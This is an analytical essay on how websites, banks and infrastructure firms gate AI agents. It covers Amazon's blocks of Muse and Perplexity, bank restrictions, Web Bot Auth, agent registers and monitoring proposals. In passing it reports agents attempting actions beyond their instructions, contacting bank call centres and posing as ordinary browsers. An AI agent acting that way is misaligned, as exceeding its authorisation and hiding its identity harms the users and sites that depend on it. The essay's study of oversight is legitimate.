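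Hogg and Hwang would rather extend robots.txt, the file sites use to tell crawlers what they may do, into an open standard that treats every crawler alike. They concede that many AI crawlers ignore robots.txt, which is Cloudflare's stated reason for blocking them outright. Someone would still have to enforce an open standard, even if it settled who writes the rules.

### The outage of 18 November 2025

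Cloudflare's bot-management system caused one of the company's worst outages. According to Cloudflare, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which made a routine query produce a file about twice its normal size. The file lists the features that a machine-learning model uses to compute bot scores, and Cloudflare sends a new copy across its network every few minutes. The software that reads the file had a fixed limit on the number of features, and it crashed when the larger file exceeded that limit.

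From about 11:20 UTC, people trying to reach sites behind Cloudflare got error pages. Engineers first suspected a huge traffic flood. They had most traffic moving again by 14:30 and all systems working normally by 17:06.

Some customers were still using an older version of Cloudflare's software, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Those with rules blocking low scores would have turned away both people and agents. Customers on that version whose rules didn't use the score saw no effect. Most customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used Cloudflare's own challenge tool, which had also failed.

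That last failure weakens the defence that site owners can always overrule their provider. A small provider can also break its own filter, but fewer sites go down. Cloudflare's error reached unrelated sites within minutes, and a deliberate change to the scoring could spread the same way. The outage was an accident, though, and lasted less than six hours, so it is evidence of how widely one operator's decisions can affect sites, not of how the operator uses that power.

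### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Muse launched. Amazon had first asked Meta to exclude its store from the assistant, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Muse users who try to shop there now see a warning that an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's conditions of use.

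Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports Amazon's three main reasons for blocking Muse, Meta's AI shopper: Meta didn't ask permission, Muse doesn't identify itself, and it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon adds that Muse can open account pages and order histories. Meta replies that Muse uses stored passwords without being able to see them, asks users before it does anything sensitive, and runs alongside a second agent that approves whatever it sends online. No outsider has published a check of either company's account.

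Amazon compares personal agents to businesses that already buy on other people's behalf. Food delivery apps identify themselves to restaurants, and online travel agencies to airlines, as Thubron reports in *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent*. The comparison is a good argument for having agents identify themselves (the next section covers how they can prove who they are). It is a weaker argument for refusing them, because restaurants and airlines generally want the orders.

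Amazon also has the commercial reason that Lin and colleagues describe. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* argues that agents could threaten Amazon's advertising income by replacing its site as the place where shoppers start their searches. Amazon also has a rival product, Buy for Me, which purchases goods from other brands' sites. Amazon says that this agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out, so the company is at least following the rule it wants others to follow.

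If security were Amazon's only reason, it would have reason to admit an agent that identified itself and handled passwords safely. So far it has offered Meta talks but has not published conditions for entry. Until it does, its conduct won't show whether security is the only reason.

### The banks

JPMorgan Chase announced its block on 13 October, during its quarterly earnings call. Chief executive Jamie Dimon said outside agents were too risky for clients and the bank, and that thousands of them might go rogue, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Other banks followed within days. The table draws mainly on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, while the Bank of America row draws on IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

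| Bank | Date in 2026 | What it restricts | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Outside agents acting inside retail accounts | Share read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Money leaving an account without a human's approval | Wait for the approval methods it is developing with AI companies |
| Citigroup | 16 October | Outside agents logging in or making transactions | Share limited read-only data through approved services |
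| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Unauthorised agents trying to move money | Use information-only connections once Schwab has built them |
| Wells Fargo | Terms from 24 November | Nothing outright | Use agents at their own risk |

The banks have a strong security case for blocking agents. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions, and the bank's systems can't tell it from the customer. Maynard thinks a better detector wouldn't fix this, because the customer did hand over the password and the agent's requests don't show what the customer asked for. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays reports by Axios and Reuters that some agents attempted actions beyond their instructions and some contacted banks' call centres.

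There is little evidence of harm, and neither report confirmed that any customer had lost money. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, told Axios that it hadn't seen rogue agents in its systems. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week to move client money, a small number for a large brokerage. Banks can reasonably act before a theft happens, but customers have to trust them about how large the danger is.

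Banks also stand to lose money if agents work well. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household savings out of checking accounts that pay about 0.1% into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn the highest return, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. The bank therefore accepts that software may move customers' savings, provided that the bank runs it. It can supervise its own tool much more closely than Meta's, but it has set no date for letting outside agents do the same job under safeguards. The route it leaves open for reading balances is through Plaid and similar services, and it has moved to charge them for access to customer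 data.

The banks' new contracts shift risk to customers as well as controlling agents' access. From January 2027, JPMorgan's terms will treat customers who give an agent access as having authorised everything it does. Wells Fargo's terms do much the same and also disclaim any duty to monitor agents. Wells Fargo customers can use an agent if they bear the losses, while most of the other banks don't offer that choice. Changing banks is slow, and few banks let an agent pay bills, so the banks come closer to being gatekeepers than any single shop does.

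### Yelp and other paid or restricted entry

Yelp, the review site, admits AI agents only if their makers join its paid data-licensing programme, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*. The reports mention no security reason, but a commercial one is easy to infer. Yelp's reviews are its product, it already licenses them to other companies, and an agent that reads them to a user takes that product without showing Yelp's pages. The fee may be acceptable to Meta or OpenAI but still keep out a developer with a few hundred users, or an open-source agent with no company behind it.

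eBay's user agreement bans buying agents that lack the company's permission. UA.News reports that Delta doesn't allow agents to book tickets, but Engadget found only that the airline has no integration for them and hasn't confirmed blocking them deliberately. Users have also complained that agents fail on the Cars.com and Amtrak sites, which may be caused by accidents, new policies or faults in the agents.

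Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, by contrast, have agreed to let Muse buy on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. Meta argues to other shops that refusing a personal agent means refusing the customer behind it. If enough customers agree, a shop that blocks agents will lose sales, and competition will limit its power. For now the pressure is weak. In a survey by the payments company NMI, only 3% of American adults trusted AI agents to complete purchases, ynet reports.

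### Amazon v. Perplexity

The fight over Muse followed a similar one between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. In November 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep the assistant out of its store, then sued, accusing Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts and presenting the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep out AI agents because they don't look at its ads.

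Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar Californian law. The CFAA forbids anyone to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. A company that sues under it must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Shopping agents raise two questions that the law's drafters didn't foresee. When the customer agrees to the visit and the site refuses, a court must decide whose permission counts. It must also decide whether the customer or the company that makes the agent is accessing the computer.

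In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with it. A company that continues after a written demand to stop breaks the law, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied similar reasoning to Perplexity's assistant, Comet. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered users' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and she barred Comet from Amazon while the case continued, according to The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

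The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026 after looking at how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating Amazon's site, according to the passage of the opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it is the one who accesses Amazon. Perplexity therefore probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so the judges didn't need to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the customer's consent.

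The judges also worried that Amazon's theory might make it a crime for an ordinary shopper to use an agent, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Courts usually read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. The judges thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief asking the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

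The ruling left Amazon with plenty of power. It covers only the anti-hacking laws, only this assistant and only the evidence then before the court. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its contracts with customers, and nothing in the ruling obliges it to admit agents or remove its technical blocks. (Proposed duties to grant access belong with the rules that limit operators.)

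Eric Goldman, who hosts the blog where McCarthy's analysis appeared, warns that if the shopper is the one who accesses the site, Amazon may be able to sue the shopper, and people would have to check every site's terms before sending an agent there. He also thinks sites need legal backing to keep out hostile visitors, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need.

Goldman also expects courts to look closely at how much of the work an agent's maker does. That matters for Muse, which runs in a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, whereas the court described Comet's users as reaching Amazon through their own computers. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a cloud agent, since the customer still gives the order, or could decide that Meta is the one accessing the site.

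On 10 September, the appeals court left in place its ruling against Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading that court. It claims that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what Perplexity told the judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

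At a 20 November hearing, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). An employee's actions are easier to attribute to the company than a customer's. By 1 December the judge had removed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

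Amazon has blocked Muse since September without a court order, so Perplexity's victory doesn't help shoppers who want to use Muse there. Agent makers have more at stake, because the final outcome will affect whether they risk liability under an anti-hacking law when a customer authorizes an agent to use a website that has barred it.

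## Requiring agents to prove who they are

One of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that it doesn't identify itself. Personal agents have had few convincing ways to do so. The user-agent string is easy to fake. An agent's maker can publish the internet addresses its agents use, but most agents run on rented cloud machines, and a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge to manage. The maker can also agree on a secret password with each site, which works for a few partners but not for the whole web.

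*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) lists these drawbacks and proposes that agents sign their requests cryptographically instead, a method the industry calls Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

### How Web Bot Auth works

The method uses two linked numbers called a key pair. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures but not to make new ones.

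1. The agent's maker generates a key pair.
2. It publishes the public key in a small file at a web address it controls. The draft reserves a standard location for this file on every domain, so sites know where to look.
3. Each time the agent visits a site, it signs a short text containing the site's name, the time, an expiry time and a label for the key. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. The agent sends the signature with its request, usually along with the address of the key file.
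4. The site, or an infrastructure company in front of it, fetches the public key or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the site applies whatever rule it has for that agent.

Anyone who intercepted a signature that covers only the site's name could reuse it on any page of that site until it expired. Agents can prevent most such reuse by also signing the page address and adding a random number that the site accepts only once.

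A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at a particular address. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If sites block that address, the fraudster can set up another. The draft is meant to help honest agents that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next, not to stop fraudsters from changing addresses.

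The protocol therefore gives nobody much power. A maker needs no permission to publish a key, and no outsider can revoke one. Makers can't revoke keys quickly either, because they can only delete a stolen key from the file and wait for sites to refresh their copies. The draft doesn't treat a missing signature as evidence that a visitor is harmful, and it gives sites no way to share assessments of an agent.

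A site that receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar address still has to decide whether to let the agent in. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares this to answering a door, where the site can find out who is knocking but not whether to open. Most sites will want someone else's opinion on that, usually in the form of a list.

### Cloudflare's lists

Cloudflare has kept a list of "verified bots" for years. Most are crawlers that a company runs for its own purposes, such as indexing the web. In late August 2025 it added a category called "signed agents". According to Lee's *The age of agents*, an agent qualifies if end users generally direct it, the platform it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy.

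Makers apply through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard and propose which list their agent belongs on. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose from the payments company Block, and two services that rent out browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own browser service was added the same day, and its tool for scanning web addresses was already a verified bot. Cloudflare therefore judges its own products as well as its rivals', although anyone can look up the results in its public directory.

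Verified status requires an agent to identify itself securely, behave as it claims to and commit no abuse, according to Biometric Update. Cloudflare advises most sites to let verified bots and agents in. It plans to also require companies that run agents to show how they hold their users to account, and says this will come soon but hasn't given a date.

An agent can also lose its verified status. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* introduces BotBase, a directory that tracks both good and badly behaved bots, and warns that those who abuse trust on Cloudflare's network "will be unverified". Ignoring a site's stated preferences about its content can have the same result. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a post on the developers' blog Agent Community, reports that applicants must reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes inactive entries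 and restores them when their traffic returns. This is an outsider's account, and the terms may have changed since. If this account is right, a niche agent could lose its status without doing anything wrong.

If two agents send equally valid signatures to the same site, the site may admit only the one on Cloudflare's list. Anyone can implement the protocol, but Cloudflare alone decides who goes on the list. Being listed no longer guarantees entry, but many sites follow their provider's advice.

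Listed companies also have a reason to exaggerate what a listing means. Browserbase wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it vouch for the "good intentions" of its customers' agents. Browserbase may well check its customers, but the signature adds no assurance about their intentions beyond what those checks provide.

Other companies keep lists too. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth to recognise shopping agents registered with the payment network, as Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains. A shop could accept an agent because it is registered with Visa, even if Cloudflare had never listed it. But Cloudflare is among the companies that check the signatures in both schemes.

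Cloudflare's cloudflare.pay proposal of August 2026 would also let an agent carry a human-readable name that shows merchants which organisation is behind it. Agents may decline to use one, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, but merchants may insist. Cloudflare says unidentified agents aren't inherently untrustworthy but will have to "prove themselves more", as VPN users already do. In this way, identification can become compulsory in practice even though no rule requires it.

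### The case against signed access

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to Web Bot Auth in June 2026. It accepts that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline, and it supports work on protecting sites. But it worries that a site that can reliably tell bots apart could admit only those on an approved list and charge for a place on it. Researchers, archivists and start-ups that couldn't pay would lose access to pages that anyone can read in a browser. The site could also refuse competitors or dissidents.

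Sites could block bots before Web Bot Auth existed, so EFF's argument depends on whether signatures will make sites stricter. Signatures could help a small developer who can't afford a block of internet addresses, because publishing a key costs almost nothing and makes it easier to get onto a list of approved bots. But they could also lead sites to block more. A site that blocked all unknown bots used to lose many useful ones, and if the useful ones sign, it can block the rest and lose little. The draft lets sites decide how to treat unsigned visitors, and their choices will show whether EFF is right.

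EFF gives an example that is especially hard to answer, which is that journalists and watchdogs use automated tools to find out whether a site discriminates between visitors. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the uses of their protocol. A site that recognised an investigator's bot could hide the discrimination from it, so the investigation would only work if the bot didn't identify itself. A rule that all bots must sign would therefore stop this kind of research even if every investigator got onto the list.

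Agent Community takes the point of view of independent developers. It approves of the protocol itself, but objects that Cloudflare built its programme for crawlers and added agents later, and that Cloudflare is the validator, the policy engine and the source of the statistics. It concedes that vetting gives a "verified" badge its value. It calls for a neutral directory that doesn't depend on any one company, and standard ways for an agent to state its purpose and keep receipts.

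*On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer's essay in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, starts from the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Chaffer thinks Amazon is right that agents must identify themselves. But he argues that if their identity depends on central registries, they will depend on "a handful of gatekeeping institutions", so he wants credentials that an agent can carry from one site to the next. He would also divide authority over agents, so that users authorize agents to act for them and platforms decide where those agents may act.

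Under that division, the platform can still refuse agents, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse. Chaffer partly acknowledges this, warning that an agent with perfect credentials is useless if it can't access services. He calls the resulting gap between agents "agentic inequality". Portable credentials would still help an agent's maker change registries without starting again.

Cloudflare answers such critics by saying that it builds on open standards. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni write for the company that anyone can implement Web Bot Auth and the related standards, that site owners choose their own partners, and that "Cloudflare is one option, not the whole stack." They add that Cloudflare has no privileged access to the systems its customers use.

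This is a good answer to the claim that Cloudflare owns the protocol, since a rival can check the same signatures, and Visa and Mastercard already run their own schemes. It doesn't answer the complaint about the list, because an agent's maker can't choose which list a site relies on. The same post describes Cloudflare as sitting "in the middle of all of this by design" and calls it neutral. That claim is less convincing because Cloudflare also sells access, runs agents' browsers and plans to hold their wallets.

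### Slow progress at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025, according to *WG Action* (2025), a notice from its steering group, the IESG. The charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers methods for authenticating bots and for conveying information about who runs them. It does not cover authenticating the people behind agents, or tracking or assigning reputation to bots. The group has promised to consider the effects on the openness of the web and to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

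The IETF working group planned to send two technical specifications to the steering group in April 2026 and operational guidance in August. In September, its page listed no documents for any of these three milestones. The main proposal, by Meunier and Major, was still circulating under their names in August, which in IETF practice means the group hadn't adopted it. It replaced an earlier version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, whose page carries the standard warning that such drafts have no formal standing.

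The group also has a competing idea to consider, anonymous authentication, in which a bot proves something about itself without revealing which bot it is. (The next section covers such credentials.) The agenda for its meeting of 22 July gave 40 minutes to this idea and another 40 to the signature draft (IETF, 2026). Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agent identification came up in several groups at the November meeting in San Francisco, as well as in a session on delegation and traceability. She finds most of the problems familiar from decades of work on digital identity, and asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them would mean for the people they act for.

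Companies are already deploying systems to identify agents, before the IETF has approved a standard. By the time it does, many sites will already rely on Cloudflare's lists or the card networks' registers. Because the charter excludes reputation, even a finished standard would leave control of the lists with whoever compiles them.

### Trusted Agent Delegation

Web Bot Auth identifies the agent, but the harm often comes from one of its users, as it did with the assistant Ezra and her password-guessing client. If an agent has 10,000 users and ten of them commit fraud (invented numbers), a site that can identify only the agent must either tolerate the fraud or block all 10,000 users, 9,990 of whom did nothing wrong.

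On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, which Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes as a collaborative approach to identifying and managing agents. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the proposal starts from what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle, that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent stands between them. Cloudflare also argues that sites could once block intermediaries and ask people to visit directly, but that this stops working when most traffic comes from agents.

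The proposal has four levels of identification, and a site can ask for more as the risk rises.

| Level | What the site can recognise | What it can do about an abusive user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent | Tolerate the abuse or ban everyone who uses the agent |
| Session | Requests that belong to one session | End that session, though the user can start another |
| Account | One user across many sessions, through an identifier from the agent's company or a third party | Ban that account, though the user may be able to open another |
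| Unique | One person everywhere, for example through a government ID or a proof-of-human credential | Ban the person, who can't easily return |

In the example above, a site that asked for account-level identification could ban the ten fraudsters and keep the 9,990. Part of this already works. Biometric Update describes a Cloudflare feature in early access that flags logins made by personal agents and lets a site block a single account by its hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for the account.

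Under the plan, sites would also build up a record of how each identified user behaves, so that a trusted customer stays trusted when an agent does the shopping. When a site reports an abusive user, the company that runs the agent would have to act, much as email providers act on reports of spam. This would move some of the cost of fraud from sites to agent companies. Consumers seem to agree with that, since 65% in SEON's poll would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud.

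It also moves power to those companies. A person whose agent handles email, shopping and travel could lose it for all three because one shop complained. Biometric Update's account describes no appeal for a user whom a site wrongly reports. It is also unclear what would happen to an agent that someone runs at home, with no company to receive complaints. Rijo notes that Cloudflare mostly limits its argument to agents that run remotely and treats local ones separately.

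The sponsors would gain too. Tools for Humanity sells World ID, a credential that would qualify for the top level, and Cloudflare would decide whether an agent company's evidence of discipline is good enough for verified status. The two companies have invited agent builders, cloud platforms, and compliance and payment firms to join a coalition that will take the problems to the IETF. Rijo points out that the coalition hasn't named its members, and Biometric Update's account of the invitation doesn't include any group that represents users.

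The graduated design is still better than banning whole agents, provided that sites use the lowest level of identification that works. A news site doesn't need to know who is reading, but a bank needs to know who is asking it to move money. But the proposal leaves the choice to each site, and managers who fear blame for fraud have reason to ask for more identification than they need.

### The research case for agent IDs

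Researchers argued for agent identity before shops and banks began to demand it, and they were as concerned with accidents as with fraud. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues describe three situations: a user can't tell whether a system has a safety certificate, an investigator doesn't know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody knows whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They propose giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and letting those who deal with it look up information about it.

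An ID for each instance is much more precise than Web Bot Auth, whose key normally stands for a company or product. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, it could help investigators determine which copy did what. It would also produce far more records. Chan and colleagues accordingly think IDs are most warranted where a system could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting real people, and they call for further study. In their 2025 paper, IDs are one of several components, along with certification, incident reporting and ways to undo an agent's actions.

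Other proposals set out what else an agent should be able to prove. A framework published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab would let users delegate specific powers to an agent, restrict its scope and keep a clear chain of accountability. Chaffer's "Know Your Agent" standard, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers, would record which agent is acting, who authorised it, within what limits, and what it did.

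None of these schemes can make dishonest operators take part, and an agent built for fraud may carry no ID or a false one. IDs help against such agents only indirectly, by letting sites be more suspicious of visitors without one, which raises EFF's objection again. IDs are more certain to help when an honest company's agent goes wrong, because the company has reason to take part and to respond when contacted.

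### Many identities and who keeps the register

A register is useful only if a banned agent can't return under another name. Suppose a fraudster earns an average of g from each identity before a site bans it, and a new identity costs c. The fraud is profitable as long as g is greater than c. With Web Bot Auth alone, c is almost zero, because anyone who owns a domain can create as many subdomains as they like and publish a key at each.

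A register can raise c, the cost of each attempt, by requiring a refundable deposit. Suppose the gain g is $5 at a shop and $2,000 at a bank (both numbers are invented). At the shop, a $20 deposit turns each attempt into a $15 loss, while an honest maker eventually gets the money back. At the bank, the deposit would have to exceed $2,000, and some small developers couldn't pay it. A deposit that protects the bank would be needlessly high for the shop.

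Sites can also lower g by letting unknown agents read but not buy, which leaves a fraudster little to gain from a fresh identity. They can relax the limit as an agent builds up a record. This doesn't require a central register, because the signature lets a site recognise the same agent next time. But a new agent then has to earn trust separately at every site, while a well-known one starts with trust because of its maker's name.

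| Who keeps the register | Example | Who can remove an agent | Creating many identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Cloudflare's directory | The company | Hard if it vets every application |
| Several bodies | Visa's and Mastercard's schemes | Each body, from its own register | As easy as the most lenient body that sites accept |
| A state | A public register of agents, similar to one for vehicles | A public authority | Hard if it checks the applicant's legal identity |
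| A public ledger | ERC-8004 | No central body | Easy, unless someone adds a cost or a check |

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It gives each agent an entry that links to a description of it, and it provides shared registers for feedback from clients and for the results of independent checks. No company can refuse to register an agent. But someone who makes a thousand agents can have them give one another good feedback, a problem the standard acknowledges. Sites would need a service to decide which feedback to trust, and that service would hold much the same power as Cloudflare's list does now. But sites could switch services without agents having to register again.

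Registers kept by several bodies look like the best compromise, but they can still concentrate power, as the web's security certificates show. Many organisations issue the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site, and a few browser makers decide which issuers to trust. When Google and others lost confidence in Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, they stopped trusting its certificates, and sites had to replace them. The browser makers had good grounds, and the episode showed that a large issuer could be held to account, but it also showed that they were the real gatekeepers. For agents, that role could fall to the infrastructure companies that check signatures for sites.

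A state register could offer protections that the private ones lack, such as a legal right to reasons for a refusal and a court that can overturn it. It would also let a government decide which agents may operate, and officials could use an agent's entry to trace its user. Whether the protections or the government's added power matters more depends on the country. An agent that works across borders might need to register in many countries.

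### What governments require so far

Most existing law requires disclosure that an agent is AI, which is a weaker requirement than proof of identity. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. These rules protect people who talk to machines, but they don't help a website find out whose agent is trying to buy something.

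The EU's rules on identity for people may matter more. Member states are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and very large online platforms must accept them from users who choose to log in with them. If users could let their agents present these wallets, they could serve as the top level of Trusted Agent Delegation without a private company issuing the credential. But the wallets were designed for people, and someone would have to define how a person authorizes an agent to use one.

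In China the state has closer oversight of both agents and their users. Internet companies have long had to collect users' real names for many services. Since July 2025, people have also been able to verify their identity through a national government service, which is officially voluntary. Providers of certain algorithms must also file them with the internet regulator. A Chinese agent company may therefore already be able to connect an agent's action to a named person, and the authorities can require it to do so.

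The United States has no national digital identity and no general federal requirement that agents identify themselves to websites. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards, began consulting in February 2026 on how organisations should identify and authorise the agents they use. In practice, Cloudflare, the card networks and the websites themselves set the rules for agents visiting other people's sites.

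## What defenders can see, and credentials that reveal less

A website that can check an agent's identity can also keep a record under that identity. How much the record reveals depends on the defence, because different defences need to observe different things.

| Defence | What the operator must observe | What this can reveal about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Agent screening | Internet address, software name, timing, pages requested | Where the user's agent goes, and when |
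| Agent identity | A name or number that stays the same between visits, sometimes with the user's account | Who sent the agent, and which visits belong together |
| Monitoring of a hosted model | Prompts, files the model reads, replies, actions | Most of what the user has asked the agent to do |
| Activity logs | Stored copies of any of these | The user's past, to anyone who later gets access |

Visitors cannot withhold some of the signals that sites use to screen them. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains that every visitor has to send an internet address, but logging in is voluntary. Cloudflare concedes that sites can also use these signals to track people for advertising. An infrastructure company usually decrypts each visit to inspect it, so it can read the pages as well as the addresses.

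A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so whatever it reads has to travel there. An agent looking for a tax receipt might open 40 files, one of them a medical letter, and the developer's servers would receive the text of all 40. (A model on the user's own machine keeps the files at home.)

### How one identifier joins separate records

Suppose that a woman called Maria has an assistant that shows every site the same identifier, 7F3. Three sites each keep an ordinary log:

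| Day | Site | What the site records |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | News site | 7F3 read four articles about divorce |
| Wednesday | Shop | 7F3 bought a second phone, delivered to an office |
| Friday | Bank | 7F3 logged in as Maria and opened a new savings account |

The news site never asked for Maria's name, and the bank doesn't know what she reads. But anyone who has all three logs can match the rows that share the identifier 7F3, get her name from the bank's log, and learn that she is probably planning to leave her husband.

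This can happen without the sites co-operating, because an infrastructure company that checks 7F3 for all three sites already has the three rows. The company that runs the assistant has them too.

The assistant could instead show each site a different identifier. The sites could then no longer use the identifier to match their logs, although they might still try matching internet addresses or delivery details. The intermediary that creates the three identifiers could still link them, so this protects Maria only from the sites.

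### The case for visibility

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for collecting such records. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. An agent may take several serious steps before a person notices, and some harms, such as bias in an agent that hires staff, may show up only across many companies over several years. They assess three measures for increasing visibility.

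- **Agent identifiers** mark an agent's outputs, such as a request to a bank. The company that runs the agent decides which outputs carry one, who can see it, and whether it names a particular agent or only says that some agent was involved. An attached "agent card" could list the agent's permissions, goals, test results and user.
- **Real-time monitoring** checks actions as they happen and can stop them. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. Combined with identifiers, it could also catch a group of agents whose actions look harmless one at a time, such as thousands moving money at once.
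- **Activity logs** help investigators find out afterwards what an agent did and which user's choices led to it. Harm may appear long after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may have to outlast it.

Monitoring doesn't require logs, because a filter can delete a harmful message without keeping a copy. When the paper came out, some cloud companies already offered business customers monitoring without long-term logging.

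Chan and colleagues accept that if agents do much of what people now do, records about agents would be nearly the same as records about their users. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because one company handles everything an agent does. They therefore suggest collecting less information where the risk is low, giving most outsiders only summary statistics, and releasing identifiable records only for a compelling reason, possibly with a third party's approval.

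They worry about concentrated power mainly when people run agents themselves. A government could try to see those agents through the companies that rent out computing power, but a handful of companies dominate that market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Websites could instead refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted company, but users would then have to choose one of those companies, however much it logged. The paper doesn't call for immediate adoption of either approach. It suggests voluntary standards, free certificates for identifiers, and requiring identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as platforms that handle pathogens.

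Since then, websites have begun to ask agents for identification, but the free certificates and narrow limits haven't followed. The case for logs has also become stronger, because investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack from agents' messages that OpenAI had kept.

Companies still identify their AI agents inconsistently. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and found no standard that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. They cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A log kept under a shared key can expose a lot of customer data without showing which agent caused the damage. Tracing the cause gets harder when one agent passes work to another, because no widely used standard tracks authority across several handoffs.

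### What AI developers monitor and report

In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that when a user seems to be planning to hurt others, it sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. They can ban the account, and may refer the case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, to respect users' privacy.

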